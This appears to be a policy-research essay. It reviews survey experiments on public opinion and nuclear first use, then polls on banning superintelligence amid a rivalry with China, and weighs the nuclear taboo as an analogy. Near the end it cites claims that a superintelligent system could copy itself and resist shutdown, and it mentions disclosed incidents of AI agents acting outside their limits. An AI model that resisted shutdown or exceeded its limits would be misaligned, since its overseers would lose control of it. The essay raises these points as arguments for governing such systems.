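In the table, a third of the American officials would have advised nuclear first use, although 81% of the public opposed it. This is hard to reconcile with a taboo among people who work on policy. But these officials are a different kind of elite from Logan's officers and strategists. A government employee on Prolific may work on housing or taxes and know far less about nuclear war.

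### Advice after an enemy has gone first

In a second memorandum, North Korea has fired two nuclear missiles at an American or British carrier group and at the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 42,000 people. A poll favoring nuclear retaliation raised the share who would advise it by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the three groups, British government employees. The poll also did little to change beliefs about what the leader would prefer. The share of American officials who expected the president to choose nuclear retaliation rose by 6 points, and the share of parliamentarians who expected it of the prime minister fell slightly.

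Smetana and colleagues suggest that public opinion may matter less once someone else has broken the taboo. More participants supported a nuclear strike on North Korea than on Iran to begin with, and the need to destroy the remaining North Korean weapons could outweigh domestic politics. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that the two scenarios differ is weaker than it appears. Averaged over all three groups, the poll's effect on advice was about 19 points for Iran and 10 for North Korea. If answers to the two scenarios are independent, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is around 11 points. The poll probably had less influence on advice about retaliation, but the data don't rule out equal effects.

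### Routes from opinion to decisions

Elected politicians have reason to follow public opinion because they want to win the next election and keep the support of their party and donors. Some may also think that a democracy ought to do what its citizens want. The experiment can't distinguish these motives because they lead to the same advice. Leaders have also mentioned public reaction in real crises. Lawfare quotes Richard Nixon as saying that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused "domestic and international uproar". Statements like this are weaker evidence than the experiment, since a president can cite an expected outcry to explain a decision made on other grounds.

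Public opinion can also influence officials who don't change their own minds. In every row of the table, participants thought their leader was more likely to prefer the nuclear strike than they were to advise it, though the difference was only one point among parliamentarians who read the favorable poll. Among government employees, the favorable poll raised this expectation by around 20 points. An adviser who firmly opposes a strike and learns that 81% of the public wants one may conclude that the president is about to give in, and start looking for allies to stop him. Public approval would then strengthen the opposition inside the government. Smetana and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

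Foreign governments may also pay attention to a country's public opinion. In a third story, Pakistan has dropped four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, despite India's warning that it would retaliate. Participants estimated how likely the Indian prime minister was to prefer nuclear retaliation. When 82% of Indians in the story favored it, rather than 82% opposing it, the share of participants who thought this likely rose from 61% to 82% among American officials, from 58% to 83% among British officials and from 64% to 77% among parliamentarians.

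Participants thought the public would influence India's decision to retaliate much more than their own government's. The researchers interpret this as a double standard, and people do tend to think of their own side as principled and of others as responding to pressure. But the Indian and North Korean stories differ in who attacked whom and how many people died, as well as in nationality. A fairer test would have asked Indian officials about the same two wars.

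This belief could affect a crisis. A government whose citizens support nuclear use can make more convincing threats, which may deter an attack. The same support could worry allies who fear being drawn into a war, and make an enemy doubt that giving way would keep it safe. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion make nuclear threats more credible?* summarizes a newer study of nearly 8,000 people by Sukin and Samuel Seitz. In the study, public support made American and British nuclear threats seem more credible, while for Russia the leader's personality mattered more. Observers therefore seem to think that the public restrains democratic leaders more than autocratic ones.

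These results don't show what a president or prime minister would do. The experiment tested advisers, most of them far from the top of government, and gave them a single poll and two options. *Politically unthinkable* examines why nuclear use happens in scenarios but not in practice, and argues that scenarios should include the political factors that appear in real crises and wars. A real adviser would have to deal with allies, rival departments and a legislature as well as the public. Those obstacles could stop a strike even if no one in the government regards it as taboo.

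### Permission and pressure

Public approval of a strike may remove an obstacle for a leader who already wants one, or it may pressure a reluctant leader into ordering one. It can do the second only if the public would punish the leader for holding back.

Suppose a leader adds up the reasons like this:

case for striking = merits of the strike − political cost of ordering it + political cost of refusing

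A leader who thinks the strike is a terrible idea might rate its merits at −10. If public approval reduces the penalty for ordering it from 5 to 0, the total rises from −15 to −10 and he still refuses. For a leader who rates the merits at 3, the same change raises the total from −2 to 3, so he orders the strike. The first leader would order it only if the penalty for refusing were greater than 10.

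The approval measure asks whether people would support a leader who ordered a strike, so it mostly reflects the political consequences of ordering one. The preference measure is better evidence of the consequences of refusing. When both strikes on the al-Qaeda lab were equally likely to work, far more people approved of the nuclear one than preferred it, so a president could have used it with public approval but would have had no reason to feel pressed to. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, most people preferred it, and in Harris and Lin-Greenberg's re-run approval of the conventional strike fell. A president who chose the conventional strike in that case and failed to destroy the lab could expect a good deal of blame.

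Preble concludes that Sagan and Valentino's Iran survey can't reassure anyone who expects the public to restrain a president. The survey supports him, because a majority would have approved of bombing the city. Damon Coletta, whom Smetana and colleagues quote, goes further, predicting that in a crisis the public will clamor for a wildly disproportionate response. The evidence for that is thinner, because slightly more people in the Iran survey chose the peace deal than the nuclear strike, so a president who accepted the deal would also have had plenty of support.

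*Atomic responsiveness* can't fully separate permission from pressure either, because both would raise the share of officials in favor of a strike. Government employees who read no poll generally gave answers between those of the other two groups, which suggests that public opposition discourages officials and public support encourages them. But an official who becomes willing to advise a strike after reading a favorable poll might have wanted one all along and stopped worrying about the public's reaction, or might have opposed it and decided that refusing would be too damaging politically.

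Governments also try to shape the public opinion that is supposed to restrain them. Smetana and colleagues note that many of Russia's nuclear threats have appeared only in local, Russian-language media, which suggests that the government was addressing its own citizens. NATO has a campaign to "raise the nuclear IQ" of the public in member states, so that people are less likely to panic when an enemy makes threats. The researchers write that successful efforts of this kind could bring significant benefits.

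The article led to a dispute with Florian Eblenkamp, advocacy coordinator at the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). It began on social media, and Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"* then presented his critique with a reply by Stephen Herzog, one of the article's four authors. In *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, Herzog (2026) discusses how public opinion and democratic debate can shape decisions about nuclear use and what that means for restraint and the taboo. He also argues for keeping appropriate boundaries between analysis and advocacy.

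Officials who read that the public opposed a nuclear strike on Iran were 16 to 23 percentage points less likely to advise one than officials who read that the public supported it. Persuading citizens to oppose first use could therefore make a difference even if citizens never take part in the decision. This gives campaigners for the abolition of nuclear weapons at least as much reason for encouragement as for concern about the article's suggestion that public support for nuclear use makes deterrence more credible. They could reasonably dislike that suggestion and worry that governments will take it as advice to cultivate such support.

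## What the public says about limits on AI when a rival may get ahead

If officials' advice on nuclear strikes shifts with the polls, their advice on superintelligence may too. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Pollsters less often ask whether people would change their minds if China might get ahead, and when they do, they mostly ask about ordinary regulation, not a ban.

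### Support for a ban that costs nothing

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, shortly before launching its statement. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, 17% chose never and 40% wanted a halt until such proof exists. Only 5% wanted either technology "as quickly as possible".

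If opinion on superhuman AI divides in a similar way, most of the 64% object only for now. Someone who wants proof of safety first might rule out uncontrollable superintelligence but does not object to superintelligence as such. About half the sample expected superhuman AI within five years, so for many of them it was not a remote possibility.

In the same survey, 73% favored "slow, heavily regulated" development of AI and 64% favored an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) favored both. The two are compatible if the pause comes first, but the overlap means many of the 64% might accept regulation instead of a pause.

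A later poll used nearly the same words as the statement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the answers of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, 2026. They read that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and controllability, along with strong public support. 45% strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed, while 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

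The same voters were more certain about other limits. For example, 83% agreed that powerful AI must have mechanisms that let human operators shut it down promptly, and 14% were unsure. People seem to have firmer opinions about controlling AI in general than about prohibiting one kind of AI. The order of the questions may also have increased support for the prohibition. Before being asked about it, respondents had compared six pairs of statements about AI, one of which contrasted human control with giving AI more independence. As with Carpenter and Montgomery's questions about the ethics of bombing, people who have just endorsed a principle may find it awkward to reject an application of it.

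The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American organization that polls on AI. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control over them. 82% agreed and 8% disagreed (*AI Toplines*, 2026), and Democrats and Republicans differed by one point. But the statement is hard to disagree with, because disagreeing means accepting that a company may build something smarter than people without knowing how to control it.

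### What people choose instead of a ban

The institute also asked the same voters to choose between policies. One option, a ban, would make it illegal to build AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proves such systems safe. Another, "regulatory guardrails", would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The table includes two questions about foreign rivals for comparison.

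| Question | More restrictive answer | Other answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% agree | 8% disagree | 10% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% standards | 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban | 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban | 66% standards | 13% |
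| Safety review or fast development, after a mention of foreign competitors | 69% review | 19% fast development | 12% |
| Shared standards with other countries, after a warning about China | 55% support | 26% oppose | 19% |

Support for the ban, described the same way each time, was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. At least 42% of voters, two-thirds of those who had preferred the ban to no regulation, abandoned it when the survey offered a milder restriction. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a demand for prohibition.

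That interpretation is convincing for this ban, but the ban would have outlawed any model more powerful than the best one available in June 2026, including many that nobody would call superintelligent. A person could easily oppose it and still want to prohibit superintelligence. The alternative was also attractive, because its guardrails had to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons and from evading human control. Someone who mainly fears uncontrollable AI could choose that option believing it would keep such AI from being built. Neither option mentioned any drawbacks. The 21% therefore probably understates how many people would prohibit superintelligence if they doubted that standards could make it safe.

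The survey found a smaller shift on data centers. If the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% would ban new ones from their community. If the alternative came with guardrails, 38% would, a drop of 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. The drop may be smaller because people have reasons to oppose a nearby data center that are unrelated to AI safety, such as its demand for electricity, which guardrails on AI would not address.

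The ban had the support of 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans when the alternative was no regulation, but only 26% and 18% when the alternative was mandatory standards. So even among Democrats, a politician who proposed such a ban would get more support from people who prefer mandatory standards than from people who prefer the ban.

### How much Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and the gap was wider between people aged 65 and over and those under 30 (56% to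 26%).

In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), the public sounds much keener on American leadership in AI. In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of that leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND asks whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a competition the country must win, and answers "a resounding yes".

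Much of the contrast comes from which answers each organization groups together. Pew's three most favorable answers add up to 77%, close to RAND's 72%. The top answers are further apart. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that 22% chose "extremely important", compared with the 37% who chose 10 in RAND's survey. But choosing the top of an eleven-point scale differs from choosing the first of five phrases, so the two surveys can't show whether enthusiasm for leading declined in the year between them. Both suggest that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and that a substantial minority want it very much.

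RAND also found that, after accounting for sex, education and age, people who said they were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership in AI. They were no more or less worried than others about China leading the world in it. RAND infers that many people want the United States to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about Chinese leadership comes from their general view of China.

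If this is right, people with different concerns would respond to different arguments. Someone who wants the benefits of AI might accept a slower pace if the benefits still arrived, whereas someone who fears China would need to know what China was doing in the meantime. But the evidence for this distinction is weak, because people rated their own familiarity with AI, and those who follow it closely may have been more enthusiastic to begin with.

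In Pew's survey, 54% of Americans also thought that China was level with or ahead of the United States in developing AI. This included 36% who thought China was more advanced and 18% who considered the two about equal. Another 12% thought the United States was more advanced, and 33% weren't sure. To some extent, then, the high support for restrictions in recent polls already comes from a public that perceives a race. However, people who believe China is ahead may not have that in mind when they answer a question about superintelligence, especially if the question doesn't mention China.

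Many people want the United States to lead in AI and also want limits on it. When the AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% of respondents chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the same sample, 82% wanted no smarter-than-human AI without proof of control, so at least 53% (82 + 71 − 100) held both views. They did not have to choose between the two in either question.

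### Questions that name the rival

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this potentially meant ceding the lead to China. Republicans favored regulation less than Democrats or independents did, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, including when the question mentioned China.

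This is the most direct evidence that the public would give something up for safety, but respondents had to judge for themselves how much they would be giving up. "Potentially" ceding the lead may not mean losing it. A voter who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that stricter rules would let China overtake the United States gives up, on average, only a fifth of what she thinks the lead is worth. Another may not believe there is a trade-off, perhaps because he expects safer products to sell better. Both would count as willing to fall behind. Voters may also have pictured different consequences, since China's lead could mean a better chatbot or a decisive military advantage.

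Change Research had already found majority support for stricter rules in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. The downside given in the question was that American companies would become less competitive globally, which is a loss for businesses more than for national security. A majority in the survey also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing down Chinese AI. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and America's lead, and mostly choose safety when the two conflict.

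Voters can also avoid choosing between safety and the lead by supporting limits on the rival as well as at home. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Someone who wants strict rules at home and export controls on China may be trying to slow both sides, but she can't say so if a survey question offers only safety or the lead.

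The AI Policy Institute's two questions about rivals show how much the presentation can matter. In the first, respondents were told that some leaders want the government to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, and then that officials are concerned about national security risks. They preferred more safety review to faster development by 69% to 19%, but neither option included a statement that the United States would fall behind. The other question was about working with other countries on shared safety standards, and it included the opposing argument that such agreements could slow progress while adversaries like China continued without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%.

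The warning about China may not explain all of the 14-point gap, because the policies differed too. The first question concerned American reviewers, and the second concerned an international agreement that, according to its opponents, might give foreign governments influence over American companies. Some people would object to that regardless of China. To isolate the warning's effect, the institute would have had to ask half its sample about shared standards without the warning.

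The alternatives a question offers matter at least as much for Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they supported shared standards by 49% to 33%. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the country should coordinate with other nations or act independently, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently, and six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. The Fox question made people choose between cooperation and national independence, while the AI Policy Institute's question described cooperation as a way to manage dangers that cross borders. Campaigners for shared standards and their opponents could each quote a recent poll that seems to show Republicans on their side.

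Other polls on the rivalry are harder to use. TIME reports that a large majority of voters were skeptical of racing to build ever more powerful AI, unconstrained by domestic regulations, to compete with China. Few people are likely to favor having no constraints, so voters could have objected to that part and still wanted their country to race. The Semafor article *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that want AI companies to respect copyright. More people supported guardrails on AI than considered it important for America to lead China in technology, but this doesn't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

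The questions that mention a rival are about regulation, while the AI Policy Institute's ban questions and the prohibition statement in the February poll don't mention a rival or say whom the ban would bind. A ban that China also observed would remove much of the reason to fear falling behind, but one that applied only to American companies would give China a chance to build superintelligence first. The 69% of respondents who agreed in February that its development "should be prohibited" may have imagined either kind. Some of them would probably oppose a ban that applied to their own country alone, but their answers don't show how many.

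All the dated American polls above predate the incidents involving AI agents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards. News of AI systems acting outside their limits could strengthen support for a ban, but it could also convince people that the technology is too powerful to leave to China. Repeatedly interviewing the same people is a good way to detect such changes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a panel of this kind, and 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in its latest wave had also answered in February or March. But that wave ended on July 19, so it could capture reactions to only the earliest news.

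### Opinion outside the United States

A ban would need support in other countries, above all in China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, as Allison and colleagues did to compare six weapons. Respondents were shown proposals in pairs for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to the government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally.

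Proposals that put safety first did better by 12 percentage points, which means that people chose them about 56% of the time and the others 44%. This understates the preference if a computer drew the features independently, because both proposals in half the pairs would then have had the same objective. In those pairs, the objective couldn't influence the choice, and safety-first proposals would win exactly half the time. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the two proposals differed:

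0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × *p* = 0.56, so *p* = 0.62

A 62% to 38% majority is still much narrower than the 69% to 19% in the AI Policy Institute's American survey. That survey described specific dangers such as bioweapons, while the conjoint experiment asked people to weigh safety against innovation in general. The conjoint experiment also had no "not sure" option for undecided respondents.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time if they had no preference. Respondents in five countries preferred international to national regulation. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental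 politics, where opinion also follows a country's competitive position.

The two countries whose agreement matters most for any ban have the publics least attracted to international rules. But the respondents were judging rules for AI in workplaces, police forces and armies. Someone who wants national rules for how employers use AI might still want a treaty on superintelligence. The experiment provides some evidence for this, because the preference for international regulation was strongest for military AI, where other countries' choices affect everyone.

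In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who considered AI risky put more weight on safety. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use somewhat more, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. The survey covered six military uses of AI, ranging from systems that advise on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control.

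They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. That would make sense if people judge AI's dangers partly by what an enemy could do with it, because a warning about the danger would then also be a reason to have the technology. The survey didn't randomly assign anyone to feel threatened, so other explanations are possible. Distrust of Russia was also correlated with greater support for military AI in Europe, which fits the same explanation but doesn't establish it either.

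Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries. People who objected on principle to machines deciding whom to kill were especially likely to reject it, but that objection was only weakly related to their views on military AI as a whole. Jungherr and colleagues therefore describe public opinion as conditionally permissive, with unease concentrated on weapons that kill without human control.

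### Messages about an arms race in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes an early experiment on rivalry with China. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the report in June 2018, when few people had used anything like today's chatbots, so the levels of support are mainly of historical interest. Asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, 31% supported developing them and 27% opposed it.

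Everyone in the arms-race experiment read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race and investing billions of dollars in it. One group of about 500 read nothing more. The others each read a short news article:

- A senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
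- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed for AI to serve all of humanity.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

On average, people weakly agreed with both racing and cooperating. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, where 0 would mean that the answers were unrelated and −1 would mean that everyone who favored one policy opposed the other to a matching degree. Most people evidently didn't think they had to choose between the two, although each statement described how its policy would set back the other goal.

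Neither the official's call to stay ahead of China nor the article quoting Hawking had a detectable effect on either answer. Musk's warning reduced support for investing in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27% in one place and call it slight in another, so reading it as 27 percentage points would be a mistake. Musk's warning also made people a little more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the group that read no article, but both are close to zero.

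A warning about the race moved people and a call to win it didn't, which is some encouragement for supporters of restraint. But all four groups, including the comparison group, had read that a race was beginning, so the experiment measures only what a further argument adds to that news. If learning about the race makes people want to compete, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups couldn't reveal it.

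It is unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's failed, since both mentioned catastrophic war. Musk may have been the more persuasive messenger in 2018, or Hawking's appeal to common humanity may have distracted readers from the danger. Zhang and Dafoe recommend testing stronger messages that explain how military investment would make cooperation less likely. Americans' belief in China's strength in AI predates the current generation of the technology. In 2018, 52% of one group called China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% of a separate group said the same of America's.

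### Autonomous weapons when a rival has them

Experiments on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement, come closer to testing how a rival's progress affects moral objections. Opponents of these weapons have a legal reason to care about polls, because the Martens Clause in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war appeals to the public conscience where no specific rule applies. Widespread revulsion might therefore count as an argument that a weapon is unlawful.

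In 2013 Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to test whether revulsion at autonomous weapons was as widespread as Human Rights Watch claimed. A majority opposed the weapons, including a majority of military personnel, and people who weren't sure tended to favor precaution. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz repeated a version of her question, but randomly varied what respondents read about the weapons. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops, and others that they would work better than the alternatives.

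Opposition to autonomous weapons weakened. *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016), from CNAS, an American security think tank with which Horowitz was affiliated, summarizes his conclusion that people's attitudes depend crucially on whether the weapons protect troops and how effective they are compared with the alternatives. He called for modesty in claims about what the public conscience forbids.

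In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that the new conditions prompted people to assume that the weapons would protect troops and work better. Whether real autonomous weapons would do either is part of the dispute, so an experiment that stipulates these benefits can show only what people would accept if the benefits were real, not that the public accepts the weapons in general.

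Horowitz replied on the same blog, Duck of Minerva, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that this was the purpose of the test. He argued that if people had still refused weapons that protected troops or worked better, it would have been especially strong evidence of opposition. This defense is fair, but his respondents heard only reasons in favor of the weapons, and he suggested that later studies compare moral, humanitarian and military arguments for and against them.

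Horowitz told a university audience that people were more likely to support autonomous weapons if they heard that other nations were developing them, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He said that when respondents learned that America's adversaries already had and were deploying the technology, "all of a sudden" their moral qualms went away.

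This is the closest available evidence on a perceived race, and it suggests that the norm is fragile. But the source is a student newspaper's account of a lecture, and it gives no figures, so "go away" could mean anything from a complete reversal to a drop of a few points. An adversary that has already deployed a weapon is also further along than one still trying to build it, and refusing the weapon at that stage can no longer keep it from existing. Someone who changes her mind then may have opposed starting the race but later decided that her country should not be the only one without the weapon.

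Horowitz and Maxey (2020) add in *Morally Opposed?* that apparent moral opposition to a new military technology may partly be doubt that it works. A rival's decision to deploy the technology could remove that doubt, because people may assume that a foreign army wouldn't use weapons that fail. If so, some of the opposition that Horowitz saw disappear was never moral. An experimenter could check by telling respondents that the rival's weapons had performed badly. People who had only doubted the technology should then go back to opposing it, while people who feared being left behind might still want their country to develop a better version.

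### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied a rival's progress towards superintelligence and then measured support for banning it. The polls that ask about a ban don't vary what they say about a rival, and those that mention China had no comparison group that read the same question without China. A majority in the Change Research poll accepted the risk of falling behind, but the poll doesn't show how many more voters would have supported strict rules if it had not mentioned that risk.

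Such an experiment would not need to be large. Suppose 69% of people support a ban when they read that China has stopped its own work, and 59% do when they read that China is a year away from success. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Weighting an online sample to match the electorate would increase the margin, to about 8 points if it reduced precision as much as in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A 10-point drop could still be distinguished from chance.

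The scenario would have to state whether the ban applies to China, since otherwise the two groups might imagine different bans as well as different rivals. Both versions would also have to describe superintelligence as equally dangerous. Otherwise, people who read that China is close to success may infer that the technology is easier to control than they had thought, and they could then support a ban less because they feel safer, even if they have no wish to compete.

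## Whether the weapons findings carry over to a taboo on superintelligence

Until someone runs such an experiment, the weapons studies are the best available guide to how support for a ban on superintelligence would hold up once keeping the ban had a cost. They suggest a pessimistic argument:

1. Most people endorse a prohibition when a pollster asks about it in general terms.
2. Many of them abandon it when breaking it would bring their own side a concrete benefit, such as a better chance of destroying a target or fewer dead soldiers.
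3. The belief that a rival is racing to build superintelligence supplies such a benefit, because whoever builds it first might gain a lasting advantage.
4. Support for a taboo on superintelligence would therefore fall just when the taboo was most needed.

No published work appears to make this argument as a whole, so it has to be judged as an analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them by subject into the early control of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no category for taboos or public opinion.

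The closest published claim is about officials. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that similar reasoning in an AI race could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. This is a conjecture about officials, and it leaves open what the public would do.

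The polls support the claim about general endorsement, though campaigners sometimes read too much into them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, presumably counting everyone except the 5% who favored unregulated development. But people can want their country to go slowly and still object if a rival is going fast, and many Americans already believe there is such a rival. Swartz reports that a majority supports stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This is the best direct evidence against the pessimist's conclusion, though a ban would require more than stricter rules.

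The rest of the argument depends on how closely building superintelligence resembles launching a nuclear strike.

### Forbidding construction instead of use

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons, but a government that accepts it can still own thousands of them. A taboo on superintelligence would have to forbid building it, because the fear is that nobody could switch it off once it existed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, draws the same contrast with the Nonproliferation Treaty, which limits a threat that already exists.

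The decision to build the bomb is therefore the better nuclear parallel, and it supports the pessimist. Hatz recounts that before anyone had a bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, with limited success at best. In 1939 he also helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Germany never came close, but fear of a German bomb drove the American project. A mistaken belief about a rival thus led a man who had tried to prevent the weapon to help start the race for it. The public knew nothing of this, so the episode can't show how voters would react.

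Building superintelligence also has no single moment of decision. A nuclear strike takes one order, and afterwards everybody would know that somebody had broken the taboo, whereas AI improves model by model. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that researchers' assessments of what it can do are often inaccurate. So people could disagree for years about whether a company had broken a taboo on superintelligence.

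Supporters of a taboo then have to decide where to draw the line. If they draw it at superintelligence itself, the warning may come too late, but an earlier line would forbid products that people want. Only about a fifth of American voters preferred banning anything beyond the best models of June 2026 to setting mandatory standards. The draft treaty would draw the line early, barring its parties from even seeking to develop superintelligence and allowing some weaker forms of AI only under international supervision.

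Gradual development mostly strengthens the pessimistic case, because a person can accept every small step without ever feeling that she has given up a principle. But it also gives supporters of a ban more time to answer their opponents. The weapons scenarios are persuasive in large part because they describe an emergency, such as a terrorist bomb two weeks away or soldiers dying on the road to Tehran, whereas a race to superintelligence could last for years. When Sagan and Valentino paired arguments about nuclear use with replies, the replies cancelled most of the arguments' effect.

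The people breaking the norm would also be different. Respondents who deferred to a president at war are unlikely to defer to a technology company in the same way. They might defer more to a government program, and in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project.

### No record to protect

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, called the absence of nuclear war the most spectacular event of the previous half-century. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he recalls that the novelist C. P. Snow predicted in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically, and that nobody seemed to find this exaggerated.

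Schelling also lists leaders who did not use nuclear weapons when a strike might have helped them. In 1973 the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorize a nuclear strike on Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal, although they were an ideal target with no civilians nearby. The Soviet Union fought a long and disastrous war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Each such decision lengthened the record of non-use that the next leader would have to break.

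Eighty years of nuclear restraint allow opponents of a strike to warn that it would set a precedent. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, this was the only argument that remained persuasive after people had heard the reply to it. Nobody can make the equivalent argument about superintelligence, because a country that built it would not be ending a long record of restraint. This considerably strengthens the pessimistic case.

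The Hague ban on gas shells, agreed in 1899, came before the weapon but did not prevent gas warfare. In 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which the ban did not cover. The stigma against chemical weapons survived this failure and later grew stronger. A norm against superintelligence may not be able to recover from a similar failure if the technology is as dangerous as the norm's supporters believe.

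The nuclear record is also a reason not to be too pessimistic. Snow was wrong, even though Press and colleagues later found only a weak public aversion to nuclear use. Restraint can evidently last a long time without deep moral conviction among the public, as long as leaders have other reasons for it. But only a handful of governments can order a nuclear strike, whereas Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Some of the people behind those projects dismissed safety concerns. Few of the projects have anything like the necessary computing power, but a norm against building superintelligence has to hold among all that do, because the least cautious developer can go ahead even if the others think the risk is too great.

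### A danger to one's own side

The most important reason to doubt the analogy is that the people killed in the weapons experiments' scenarios were nearly always foreigners, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this point in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI in 2026. He writes that a superintelligent system could copy itself and resist being shut down, unlike a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument. He concludes that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control.

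Survey respondents are less willing to approve of nuclear use when the enemy can retaliate. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence might deter them more reliably than retaliation does. Threats of retaliation have the credibility problem that *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes, but an uncontrolled AI would cause damage without any government having to order it.

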